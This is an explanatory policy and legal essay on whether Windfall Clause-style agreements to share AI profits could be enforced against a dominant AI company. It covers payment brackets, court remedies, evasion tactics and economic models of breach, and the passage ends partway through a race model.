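# Whether binding agreements to share AI-generated wealth can hold a company that has become dominant

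## What an agreement to share AI wealth promises, and how a company could ignore it

A wealth-sharing agreement is a legally binding promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to pay money or hand over shares for public benefit. The case for such agreements rests on the forecast, which may prove wrong, that AI will take over much of the work people now do for pay and that a few companies will collect most of the resulting income. If that happens, wages could fall while the owners of those companies grow richer than any group in history. An agreement signed beforehand would send part of the money to everyone else.

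The promise matters most when the company is hardest to hold to it. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars a year also has hundreds of billions to spend on lawyers, lobbying and new technology. By then it may be a dominant developer, meaning an AI company whose wealth or control of key technology gives it great power over markets and governments. The agreement might not hold against such a company. The Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2020, makes the problem concrete by putting numbers on the promise.

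### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The commitment was meant to cost a company almost nothing in ordinary times and a great deal if it earned a "windfall". The report suggested a rough threshold of annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total annual output of the world economy.

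The signatory could be any organisation that builds or uses AI capable of earning such profits, including a state or a university, though the proposal concentrates on private companies. The company owes its promise to a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on, and that may sue if the company does not pay. The proposal leaves the design of this body mostly open. Its aims are for the distributor to spend well, answer to outsiders for its decisions, give the people it serves some say, and keep companies willing to take part, and it acknowledges that these aims can conflict. The proposal's default is to spend the money worldwide, since a national tax would mostly benefit citizens of the country where the successful company is based.

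### What a signatory would owe

The sum depends on the company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues gave one set of rates as an illustration and expected later work to improve on it. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit within its range. The dollar figures below assume a GWP of $128 trillion, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast for 2026 cited in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

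| Annual profit as a share of GWP | The same range in 2026 dollars | Share of that slice owed | Total owed at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% | $11.5 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% | $2.3 trillion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% | No fixed cap |

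"The Windfall Clause" works through an example set in 2060. A company makes $5 trillion in profit from AI in a year when the world economy produces $268 trillion, a figure forecast by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (both sums are in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion of profit. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, which covers profit up to 1% of world output. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the year's profit, and about 95% of it comes from the 20% bracket. The $5 trillion was chosen to simplify the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

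Several features of the brackets could make a company more likely to pay. The total owed rises smoothly, so one more dollar of profit never brings a sudden bill and a strong reason to hide that dollar. The company also starts paying small amounts well before it earns a windfall, at a rate close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. These early payments would get both sides used to the arrangement and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the agreement to be binding.

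### Why sign early, and why sign at all

A promise to pay $488 billion sounds like something no board would approve. The authors' answer was that a company should price the promise by its expected cost when it signs. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the windfall in the example by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, the authors put the expected cost at $649 million, about 1.6 times what the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave that year. (They cut each later year's payment by a flat 10%. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still affordable for a large company.)

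That low cost rises as a company's chances improve. A company that rated its chances at one in two would face a cost fifty times as high, and the shorter wait would raise it further. This is why O’Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking".

Company law also favours signing early. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American corporations, directors must act in the company's interest, and on the authors' reading courts judge a decision by what the directors could reasonably expect when they made it. The authors compared the Clause with the stock options that Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. Those options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. The company had been worth about $100 million earlier that year, but the grant was probably reasonable at the time. Directors who signed a Windfall Clause with the windfall already in sight would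 have a much weaker defence.

If directors follow their duties, they should become less willing to sign as their company's chance of a windfall rises. The paper mentions this to reassure companies that signing would not look like a boast about future riches. But it also means that the companies most willing to sign would tend to be the ones least likely to owe anything.

The paper's main reasons for a company to sign are goodwill, recruitment and political protection. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and some prefer employers they think are responsible. One study the paper cites found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. Governments that expect a share of the profits also have less reason to seize the company or tax it heavily. A partial precedent is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian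 Congo that made enormous profits on uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had earned.

The paper adds that these benefits begin on the day of signing, while the costs fall years later, if ever. It presents this as an advantage of the Clause, and the timing probably does help persuade companies to sign. But it also weakens the promise, because a company's reasons for signing may no longer apply when the large payments come due. By then it has already enjoyed the goodwill and hired the researchers, and if it has become dominant, it may have little left to fear from governments.

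### How far off the trigger is

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only company whose estimated profits would have exceeded the threshold of 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, had profits of roughly 0.06%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1%.

At least one technology company has since crossed the lower threshold. World output in 2025 was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), so the 0.1% threshold for that year was $118 billion. NVIDIA, which designs chips for training and running AI models, reported operating income of $130.4 billion and net income of $120.1 billion for its financial year ending in January 2026. Had NVIDIA signed, it would have owed 1% of the roughly $12 billion above the threshold,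 or $122 million, using operating income as a rough stand-in for profit before tax.

NVIDIA's quarterly net income has since risen to $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about double that of the same quarter a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). NVIDIA expects a tax rate of 16% to 18% for the year, which implies a quarterly profit of around $79 billion before tax. Four such quarters would total about $315 billion, or 0.25% of GWP. At the illustrative rates, NVIDIA would owe just under $2 billion.

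NVIDIA would have to quadruple its profits again to reach the 20% bracket. That would take two more years of doubling, though growth like that gets harder as a company gets bigger. The trigger is still a long way off, but much closer than it looked in 2020.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop some of the leading AI models, are much further from the $128 billion in annual profits at which a signatory would start to owe anything. This affects who should sign, because the windfall might go to the companies that sell chips or computing power, and an agreement that covered only the developers of AI models would then collect little.

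The thresholds are set as shares of world output because a fixed dollar amount that looks like a windfall today might look modest in a much larger economy. The IMF projects world output of $158 trillion in 2031, which would raise the 1% threshold from $1.28 trillion to $1.58 trillion, and if AI speeds up growth, the threshold will rise faster. Still, profit is an imperfect guide to power. A company that spends its income on research and expansion can report little profit for years, and so owe little, while it gains control of a technology that everyone else depends on.

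### Contract, tax, shares or charter

An obligation to share wealth can take four legal forms. A contract, such as the Windfall Clause, gives the other party the right to sue. A tax applies whether or not the company agreed to it, and a legislature can raise, lower or repeal it. A shareholding makes a public or charitable body a part-owner, entitled to dividends like other owners. A public wealth fund is one way to hold such shares. A company can also write a limit into its charter or other founding documents. OpenAI did something similar when it set up a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn no more than one hundred times what they put in.

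These forms can overlap. O'Keefe and colleagues, for instance, considered a contract under which a company would hand over shares once its profits or market value passed a set level. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the Clause as a middle way between philanthropy, which can be inconsistent, and taxation, which some fear may not be enough if a few AI companies collect most of the profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, allowed that taxation might be preferable overall. Its case for a contract was largely practical. A contract requires the consent of individual companies, while tax reform requires a political majority. O'Keefe and colleagues also thought a contract could spread the money across borders more easily than most taxes do.

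### Four ways to ignore an agreement

If a company has signed an agreement and received the windfall but would rather keep the money, it has four broad options, which it can combine.

The mildest way to escape the agreement is avoidance, which means arranging profits, assets or corporate structure so that the company owes little or nothing. For example, a company could book its AI profits in a sister company that never signed the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues examined this move and two others: paying the profits out as dividends before meeting the obligation, and selling the AI business to a company outside the agreement. They thought careful drafting and existing law could block much of this, though they expected other loopholes to remain. They also argued that a sale would not help, because the sale price counts as profit and the agreement takes its share, so the seller's shareholders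 lose out unless the buyer pays the full value of the business. That reasoning is sound when the buyer has different owners. If the same people own both companies, they gain from a low price, because it keeps more of the value in a company that owes nothing under the agreement. A court might well treat such a sale as a sham, but somebody would have to bring the case and win it.

A more direct method is breach, in which the company fails to do what the agreement requires and accepts the legal consequences. A company that owed $488 billion could withhold it, let the distributor sue, and pay whatever the court awarded several years later. Lawyers call this efficient breach when it costs the company less than keeping its promise. Whether it does depends largely on how much a court would order and how long the case would take.

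A company can also try to influence the people who make and enforce the rules. One way is regulatory capture, in which officials who should regulate a company serve its interests instead. A company with enough allies in government could, for example, obtain a small new tax on AI profits and then have officials declare that the tax replaces the agreement. The Windfall Clause leaves some room for this. To avoid charging a company twice, O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommended that a suitable tax replace the Clause, and suggested that an independent body might decide which taxes qualify. A company that wanted to escape the agreement would then have a strong incentive to influence that body. O'Keefe and colleagues also listed cruder methods, including bribing or threatening lawmakers, judges and witnesses.

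The last option is to defy a final court judgment or a lawful government order. After losing its final appeal, a company could refuse to transfer the money and warn that any attempt to seize its assets would shut down the AI systems that hospitals and banks rely on.

Protection against one of these does little against another. A precise definition of profit will hinder a company that is looking for loopholes, but not one that has decided to ignore the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues, who designed the Clause, wrote in the 2019 paper that good drafting could deal with part of the problem of circumvention, and that most of what remained would come from companies that intentionally flout their legal commitments. They said of those problems that "the Clause probably cannot solve them alone".

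In the longer report of 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledged that a company owing windfall payments would by definition be "one of the most powerful agents in the world", and might use its money and technology to undermine enforcement. They suggested some protections, such as choosing reliable courts and giving distributors a stake in the company, but conceded that the rule of law depends on much that no contract can control. They thought the Clause itself would help a little, because sharing profits would leave the company with less power to abuse. But the payments can weaken the company only after it has made them, and under the illustrative rates a signatory gives up less than 1% of its profit until it reaches windfall size.

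## What a court could order if the company broke the agreement

Suppose a company has signed a wealth-sharing agreement, publishes accounts that show a windfall, and refuses to pay. This is the easiest case for the counterparty, the person or body that is owed the promise and can sue to enforce it. The judge mostly has to calculate the payment from the rates in the contract, the profit in the accounts, and an official estimate of the size of the world economy. The court doesn't have to predict whether AI will make the company that rich, because it already has. Unless the contract has some other flaw, the court should order the company to pay in full, although the counterparty may have trouble collecting the money.

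A company with good lawyers would therefore break the agreement sooner, while the windfall is only a prospect, perhaps by selling its most promising technology to a company outside the agreement. The court would then have to put a value on money that nobody has earned yet. John Bridge studied this problem for *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a planned series on the Windfall Clause in seven legal systems that descend from English law. He feared that weak remedies could make the agreement "practically unenforceable". Bridge wrote as a law student, recommended that an experienced barrister check his analysis, and shelved the project in 2023, so his conclusions are only a starting point.

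### Damages for a windfall that has not arrived

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, money a court orders the party in breach to pay. English judges try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the agreement. When that depends on events that never happened, the judge estimates how likely they were and scales the award to match. If the judge thinks the chance was no more than "remote speculation", the judge awards nothing for it.

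Suppose a promise would be worth $100 billion to the counterparty if the windfall came. A judge who put the chance of that at 10% would award $10 billion, one who put it at 2% would award $2 billion, and one who called it remote speculation would award nothing.

Bridge feared that many judges would order nothing. The claim that one company is about to earn more than 1% of gross world product could sound absurd until it happened. The counterparty would have to prove it with technical evidence, much of it in the company's own files, and anyone planning a breach could keep their discussions off the record. This fear is a little less convincing now that NVIDIA's profits have passed the Clause's lower threshold of 0.1% of gross world product, but a judge could accept that and still doubt that a particular AI developer would ever reach 1%.

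English courts normally value a loss as of the day of the breach, which favors a company that breaches before the windfall arrives. They can choose a later date if the counterparty treats the contract as still in force and first asks the court to enforce it. A large commercial case can take years, and if the windfall arrived before the judgment, the company would struggle to keep arguing that it was speculative.

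Delaware courts may be more generous. In *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc.* (Seitz, 2015), the state's Supreme Court dealt with a company that regretted a promise once its prospects improved. SIGA owned an unproven smallpox drug and was running out of money in late 2005. It drew up terms for licensing the drug to PharmAthene for $6 million plus later payments and royalties. The two companies then planned a merger, and PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million. They agreed that if the merger fell through, they would negotiate in good faith for a licence on those terms. After the drug did well in trials and government grants arrived, SIGA called off the merger and asked for $40 million to $45 million upfront and half the profits for a licence.

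A lower court awarded PharmAthene $113 million for the profits it had lost. SIGA appealed, arguing that the figure was too speculative, and lost. Justice Seitz, writing for the majority, reasoned that a company cannot escape damages by pointing to uncertainty that its own breach created. The injured party must prove with reasonable certainty that it lost something, but the amount can be an estimate. The judge may also consider that the breach was deliberate.

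Under that rule, a developer that deliberately broke its promise on the eve of a windfall would benefit less from the doubt. But *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Must Read Contract Decision* (Delaware Litigation, 2015) pointed out that Delaware courts still award nothing for speculative profits. Before the windfall, the company could argue that it is uncertain whether the counterparty has lost anything, not just how much. *Negotiation in Good Faith* (Richter, Simmons and Weinstein, 2016) also described the lower standard of proof as a rule for preliminary agreements, whereas a Windfall Clause would be a finished contract. Even in SIGA's case the outcome was hard to predict, because the court that awarded the $113 million had earlier ruled that such damages were too speculative.

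### Ordering the company to keep its promise

The counterparty could also ask for specific performance, a court order requiring the company to do what it promised instead of paying compensation. The judge would not need to estimate the windfall in advance, because the company would have to pay the agreed share of whatever profits it later made.

English judges have discretion over whether to order a party to perform a contract, and they usually refuse when money would make up for the loss just as well. They are more willing to order performance when the buyer cannot get the thing elsewhere, as with land or shares in a private company. A promise to pay cash looks like an obvious case for damages, but the counterparty could still end up with nothing. The company could argue that the judge should not order performance because damages are adequate, and then argue that the loss is too speculative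 for damages.

A judge might well reject this. Delaware courts can grant an injunction, an order that forbids or requires some act, when money is not an adequate remedy, and they accept that it is not adequate if the amount would be speculative. O'Keefe and colleagues described that rule while considering lawsuits by a company's own shareholders, but another party to the agreement could try using it against the company.

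Even so, English judges will not order specific performance of a pure gift. They also will not make a company break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith, and a company could use that rule to put its technology out of the court's reach.

### Selling the technology to a company that never signed

Bridge gave an example in which company A has signed the agreement and company B has not. A majority shareholder in A privately believes that one of its business units has an 80% chance of soon producing AI that would trigger the agreement, but few outsiders think so. The shareholder gets A to sell the unit to B in exchange for new shares in B, which A then distributes to its own shareholders as a dividend. If B earns the windfall, it owes nothing under the agreement, and A's shareholders collect part of the windfall as owners of B.

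Suppose A sells the unit at its market value of only $50 billion. Even if A counts the whole price as profit, that is well below the $128 billion at which a signatory starts to owe anything. If the unit then earns B $2 trillion a year, A would have owed about $156 billion of that each year at the Clause's illustrative rates, had it kept the unit.

To get an order against B, the counterparty would have to prove:

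- what the unit was worth on the day of the sale
- that this was enough to trigger the agreement
- that A broke its obligations deliberately or through negligence
- that B bought the unit in bad faith, for example to help A escape the agreement

All of these would be hard to prove together. If hardly anyone outside A expected the unit to succeed, B can plausibly say that it didn't expect success either. If the unit's prospects were well known, B would have had to pay a high price, and a share of that price would be owed under the agreement.

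English law has some defences against this sort of deal. Judges can disregard a sham company that exists only to dodge an obligation. They can also reverse a sale made to put assets beyond the reach of people with claims on the seller. But they can reverse a sale only if the seller received significantly less than it gave, which again raises the problem of proving what the unit was worth. They also cannot take the technology from a later buyer who acquired it in good faith.

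The deal would cost A's shareholders money too, because B's existing owners take part of the windfall. The $156 billion is about 8% of the unit's yearly profit, so, leaving aside B's other business, A's shareholders would need to end up with more than 92% of B to do better than if A had kept the unit and paid. B would then look a lot like a sham, unless it was an established business that already had most of the same shareholders as A.

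### Writing a stronger contract

The contract could name a huge sum for the company to pay if it broke the agreement, so that a judge would not have to estimate the loss. But English courts strike out such a term as a penalty if the sum is out of all proportion to the counterparty's legitimate interest in seeing the contract kept. The counterparty would then have to claim ordinary damages. A demand for billions would be easy to challenge if the company had not yet earned a windfall and the counterparty had paid little or nothing for the promise.

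The counterparty could reply that courts tend to trust well-advised parties with similar bargaining power to judge their own interests. Its case would be stronger if the sum reflected the payments it stood to lose. The penalty rule should not invalidate the profit share itself, because the company owes that whether or not it breaks the contract.

Bridge proposed that both sides state in the contract that a windfall is a realistic possibility. English courts can hold parties to facts they have agreed on, so the company might then be unable to dismiss the windfall as remote speculation. Courts have mostly used this rule to limit liability for misleading statements made before a contract. Bridge thought they would probably reject the new use as a disguised penalty, though he was not confident. Even if a judge accepted the statement, it would only stop the chance of a windfall from counting as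 zero, and the judge could still put it at 1%.

A panel of experts, chosen in advance, could set the damages instead. English courts rarely overturn a valuation that the parties agreed to leave to experts, and specialists in AI and economics should be harder to surprise than a judge. But experts disagree so much about the future of AI that the award might depend mainly on who sat on the panel, and the company would have a say in choosing them and would favour sceptics. The company would also know more than the panel about its own progress, so it could wait to break the agreement until the panel's estimates were far too low. Regular access to the company's confidential records would help, but few companies would allow it.

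A simpler fix, which would probably work, is for the counterparty to give something in return for the promise. In England, a company can make a promised gift binding by putting it in a deed, a formal legal document, but a judge still will not order the company to carry it out, a remedy called specific performance. A real exchange removes that obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that the distributor could take on duties such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the company's giving.

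American law makes it easier for charities to enforce pledges. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a standard summary of that law, treats a pledge to a charity as binding even if the charity did not rely on it. California and New York still require the charity to act in response, such as by setting up a body to receive the money. But the *Restatement* also lets judges limit the remedy "as justice requires", so an exchange is safer than a gift in America too.

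Bridge's last main proposal was to promise shares instead of cash, because English judges may see shares as unique and so order the company to hand them over. If the company's shares already trade on a stock exchange, it would need to create a special class that nobody could buy there, and its constitution would have to allow this. Shares could also help in the case of A and B, because a counterparty that already held shares in A would receive shares in B along with A's other owners, provided its class carried the same right to dividends. A promise to give it shares in A later would not offer this protection.

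O'Keefe and colleagues focused on making the agreement harder to evade. It would bind the parent company and cover the profits of all its subsidiaries, as consolidated accounts already do for majority-owned ones, so moving money within the group would not change the total. American companies have put off tax by keeping profits in foreign subsidiaries, but a contract can cover profits wherever the group earns them. Company law also stops a company from paying dividends out of money it needs for its debts, including any binding debt under the agreement.

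These terms deal well with tricks inside one corporate group but do much less about B, because A does not control B and B's profits never appear in A's accounts.

O'Keefe has since suggested borrowing more protections from loan contracts, in which companies often accept limits on what they do until they repay. The company might have to keep its accounts in a certain way, cover some of the counterparty's losses, and stay based in an agreed country. It would also pay the legal fees of those trying to enforce the agreement, which could matter a great deal to a distributor that had received only small payments and faced one of the richest companies in the world. The 2020 report suggested giving distributors any AI that would help the company in litigation.

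O'Keefe's preferred option was to turn the promise into a security, a financial asset like a bond that investors can buy and sell. Its market price could help with the hardest problem in the damages claim. If the right to the payments was trading at $5 billion the day before the breach, the company would struggle to convince a judge that the right was worthless. The price would be an imperfect guide to the right's value, since it would already be lower if investors expected the company to break the promise. A charity that sold the security would also give up the windfall for a smaller sum today.

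No contract can list every trick, so the counterparty would also want a general duty of good faith. American contract law implies one, and O'Keefe and colleagues relied on it as a defence against moving profits to affiliates. English judges rarely imply such a duty and may read it narrowly even when the parties write it down. Bridge advised stating the agreement's purpose at the top and adding specific prohibitions. One would bar the company from exchanging rights in its technology for shares without giving a day's notice. With that warning, the counterparty could seek an injunction before A sold the unit to B.

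A British company could also sign under Delaware law, because parties can choose their contract's governing law. They cannot avoid competition law as easily. If many AI companies signed and publicly urged rivals to join, the UK's competition authority might decide that they were coordinating to reduce competition. The agreements would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Bridge called this interpretation "a stretch", but a company that wanted to escape its promise would have a reason to argue for it.

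### When the counterparty is a government

A government would be a stronger opponent than a charity because it can afford any lawsuit and has other ways to put pressure on a company. But it can also waive the debt or settle for less.

The United States has already given up one claim to a share of a technology company's profits. The chipmaker Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip production, on terms that let the government share in profits and take money back. In August 2025 the government agreed to drop those terms as part of a deal that made it a shareholder, according to I-Connect007's *Intel, Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement to Accelerate American Technology*. The public got something in return, but the deal shows that a government can trade away a profit share when its priorities change.

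A legislature could try to prevent this by passing a law that requires the government to collect, but a later legislature could generally repeal it. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone gave the classic statement of the principle that one parliament cannot bind the next. American law is more complicated, because the Constitution limits what legislatures can do and governments can owe damages for breaking contracts.

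The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators lacked the money to close all the failing savings banks, so they encouraged healthy ones to take them over. In return, they let the buyers count part of the purchase price towards their required financial reserves. Congress banned this in 1989. Three of the banks sued, including two that regulators had seized for failing to meet the new requirements. The Court accepted that Congress could change the law, but held that the government had to pay damages for breaking its promise.

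Court enforcement protects a company from the government more than it protects the public from a lenient government. If a government promised not to impose a new AI tax in return for a developer sharing its profits, courts would read the contract as giving up the power to tax only if its terms were unmistakable. With such terms, a later tax could leave the government owing the company money. But if a later government forgave what the company owed, neither side would want to sue.

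Lawmakers can also end an agreement between private parties. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) discusses an example in its analysis of OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free travel for life to settle a claim for injuries. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to make the railway honour the Mottleys' passes. Similarly, Congress could ban AI companies from sending profits abroad, and a distributor that meant to spend the money worldwide could lose its claim.

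A state legislature would face more resistance, because the Constitution limits the power of states, but not Congress, to interfere with contracts. That protection has limits too. Mississippi chartered a lottery company in 1867 and banned lotteries the next year, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Some international investment contracts try to guard against later changes in the law with a clause saying that only the law in force on the day of signing applies. Howard and Versweyveld doubted that American courts would enforce such a clause against the US government.

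### Who else could sue

If the counterparty will not sue, someone else needs the right to. Members of the public cannot usually enforce a contract just because it would benefit them, so the agreement would have to give them that right. O'Keefe warned against relying on a very large number of individual claimants, who would find it hard to organise, though class actions, which combine many similar claims into one case, might help. O'Keefe preferred one recipient or a small number, since each would have enough at stake to make a lawsuit worth paying for.

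However, a single recipient is easier for the company to win over. If several recipients in different countries could each sue for their own share, it would be harder for any one charity or government to forgive the whole debt. AI would probably have made some of those countries richer too, so they might be able to afford a long case.

The company's shareholders might also sue to stop the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a Delaware judge would turn them down, because judges there consider the harm to innocent third parties, here the distributor and the public. They cited a lawsuit over the sale of the energy company El Paso. The judge found that El Paso's shareholders would probably win their case, but still refused to rewrite the merger contract because the buyer had never agreed to the new terms.

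The same concern for innocent parties would help company B. In another case that O'Keefe and colleagues cited, a Delaware court refused to undo a completed bank merger even though the selling bank's directors had misled shareholders, because the shareholders had not shown that the buyer did anything wrong. A court could likewise refuse to undo the sale of A's technology if the counterparty found out about it too late.

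No court has ruled on a Windfall Clause, so these predictions rest on cases about other kinds of promise. PharmAthene won $113 million in one of those cases, but the bill in the 2020 report's example was more than 4,000 times as large. Past cases offer little guidance on how a judge would treat a claim of that size.

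## What economic models say about when a powerful company pays

A company deciding whether to keep its promise compares what it would save by not paying with what it would lose by breaking the agreement. Economists' simple models of this choice can't predict what a particular company would do, but they show how large those losses would have to be for it to pay, and which of them shrink as a company becomes more powerful.

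Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2020 that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Windfall Clause for one year. Cullen O'Keefe, the Clause's lead author, published the critique with Leike's permission as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022).

Leike said his numbers were made up, and the $10 trillion figure would fit a clause that took everything above the first $1 trillion. At the Clause's illustrative rates and 2026 world output, the company would owe a little under $2 trillion. That is the most it could sensibly spend on escaping the Clause, and it is still an enormous incentive to try.

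Leike worried most about the mismatch between budgets. Lawyers have to draft the clause before the windfall, when even $10 million would seem an extravagant fee. The clause then has to withstand a search for loopholes with a million times that budget. Leike looked for past legal battles this lopsided and found nothing close. In 1990, McDonald's sued two campaigners over a leaflet in what became known as the "McLibel" case. The pair spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars, less than 1,000 times as much. McDonald's won, though the judge upheld some of the campaigners' claims.

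O'Keefe was "not very sold on this critique" because much depends on the opponent, and a single recipient with its legal fees covered would be hard to outspend. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, noted that the people owed the money would have just as much reason to spend trillions defending their claim, if they could raise the funds. Brad West, a commenter, argued that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once a company has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, the result depends mostly on the judge and the facts.

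These replies are more convincing about litigation than about how the contract is drafted, because the recipients' future trillions cannot reword a contract signed decades earlier. Diminishing returns limit how much a company can improve its odds, but they also mean that a very good attempt to escape the contract might cost only a few billion dollars.

### One year's payment

Leike's figure is the most a company could rationally spend on escaping. Whether it would try depends on everything else that breach would cost. Suppose the company owes a sum S. If it refuses to pay, it has to cover its legal costs, C. It also runs a chance, p, of losing in court and having to pay an award, D. Finally, it suffers other losses, L, such as customers who leave or a government that retaliates. A company that cares only about money will pay if

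S ≤ C + pD + L

In the Windfall Clause's 2060 example, the company owes $488 billion. If a court would award exactly that amount, S and D are both $488 billion. If the company also has an even chance of losing, the expected award is $244 billion. The company then does better by refusing to pay unless its legal costs and other losses would total at least $244 billion.

| Chance that the company loses in court | Expected award | Legal costs and other losses needed to make it pay |
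|---|---|---|
| 90% | $439 billion | $49 billion |
| 50% | $244 billion | $244 billion |
| 10% | $49 billion | $439 billion |

Legal costs alone would fall far short of $244 billion. Leike's other precedent was the American states' case against the tobacco companies, one of the largest in history. The states' legal fees in that case came to just over $8 billion, about a thirtieth of that amount, so almost all of the deterrent would have to come from the other losses.

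Economists usually defend efficient breach with cases where a seller gets a much better offer and can break the first contract, compensate the first buyer in full and still profit. The goods go to whoever values them most, and nobody ends up worse off. Breaching a wealth-sharing agreement creates no such gain, because the company keeps exactly what the public loses. The company can therefore gain from breach only because it might win in court, pay less than it owes or pay late.

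A company can gain a great deal by paying late. Suppose it values money 10% less for each year of delay. A $488 billion award paid five years from now, without interest, then costs it only $288 billion in today's terms. Even a company that was sure to lose would save $200 billion by stalling. Courts usually add interest, but that removes the advantage only if the rate matches what the company can earn on the money, and a company in the middle of an AI boom might earn far more than the court's rate.

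Becoming dominant can make breach cheaper for a company than paying. If a company owes $488 billion, has a 90% chance of losing the case and would suffer $100 billion in other losses, breach has an expected cost of $539 billion, leaving legal costs aside, so it pays. If the company then becomes dominant, better lawyers, better AI and friends in government might cut its chance of losing to 60%. Its other losses might fall to $30 billion because its customers and staff have nowhere else to go. The expected cost of breach would then be $323 billion, and the company would save $165 billion by refusing to pay.

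The debt also grows faster than the company's profits. If profits in the 2060 example were $10 trillion instead of $5 trillion, the company would owe about three times as much, or $1.49 trillion. If it had an even chance of avoiding the debt, legal costs and other losses from refusing would have to reach $744 billion to make paying worthwhile, and there is no particular reason to expect those losses to triple too.

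A contract could try to make up the difference with a larger award. At even odds, an award of twice the debt would deter breach on its own, but an English court might strike it out as a penalty. The two sides would probably settle. If both thought the odds were even, the counterparty might accept about half the money, and the company could call the result a renegotiation.

### Payments every year

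A windfall would probably last for years, and a company that refused to pay would have to deal with the same governments, workers and customers the next year. Economists model this situation with repeated games, in which people keep their promises because they want to go on doing business.

Suppose no court can force the company to pay. If it defaults, it never pays again, but it also loses benefits worth V in every later year. Let δ (delta) be the weight it puts on next year's money, so that δ = 0.9 means a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. A company that keeps its promise pays S now. In each later year it receives V and pays S again. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

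S ≤ δ(V − S) + δ²(V − S) + δ³(V − S) + …

The right-hand side adds up to δ(V − S)/(1 − δ), and the condition then simplifies to δV ≥ S.

With a payment of $488 billion and δ = 0.9, the benefits must be worth about $542 billion a year. They must exceed the payment because default frees the company from every later payment as well as this one.

Goodwill is unlikely to be worth $542 billion to the company. Even with the 38% saving on wages that O'Keefe and colleagues cited, the company would need a wage bill of about $1.4 trillion to save that much, and its wage bill would probably be smaller if its AI did most of the work.

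A tax comes closer to the size of penalty needed to deter default. An extra tax of 11% on $5 trillion in profits would cost the company $550 billion a year. But the threat works only if the government can collect the tax from a company that defaults and will spare a company that pays. Otherwise, defaulting adds nothing to the company's tax bill. The repeated game can enforce the agreement without courts, but only if the government is strong enough to punish the company.

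The agreement also needs an uncertain end date. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, discussed a model by the economist Lester Telser in which agreements hold only because nobody knows when the dealings will stop. If everyone knows the final year, the company has nothing to lose by defaulting in that year. Others foresee this, so they have no reason to reward good behaviour the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start.

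The final year for a dominant developer would be the one in which it stopped needing anything others could withhold. If both sides could see that year coming, the payments might stop well before it.

### A race in which the winner shares the prize

Companies might find an agreement to share a windfall more attractive while they are still competing for it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled a race to build AI powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly. They found that sharing the windfall could make the race safer and leave every competitor better off.

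Each company in the model chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every company with nothing. Rivalry, e, measures how bad a company thinks it would be for a competitor to win, where 0.5 means half as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader's best choice of safety is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

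The Windfall Clause adds two numbers. One is τ (tau), the share of the prize that the winner has pledged to give away. The other is e_wc, which records how much a company dislikes seeing the money go to the chosen causes. At 0 it values the donations as highly as winning the prize for itself, and at 1 it thinks them no better than a disaster. The Clause multiplies rivalry by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc)

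The numerator is the share that the winner keeps. The denominator is the value of the whole prize to the winner, allowing for its dislike of the donations. The factor shrinks as the pledge grows, because a company loses less if it loses the race and so has less reason to cut corners.

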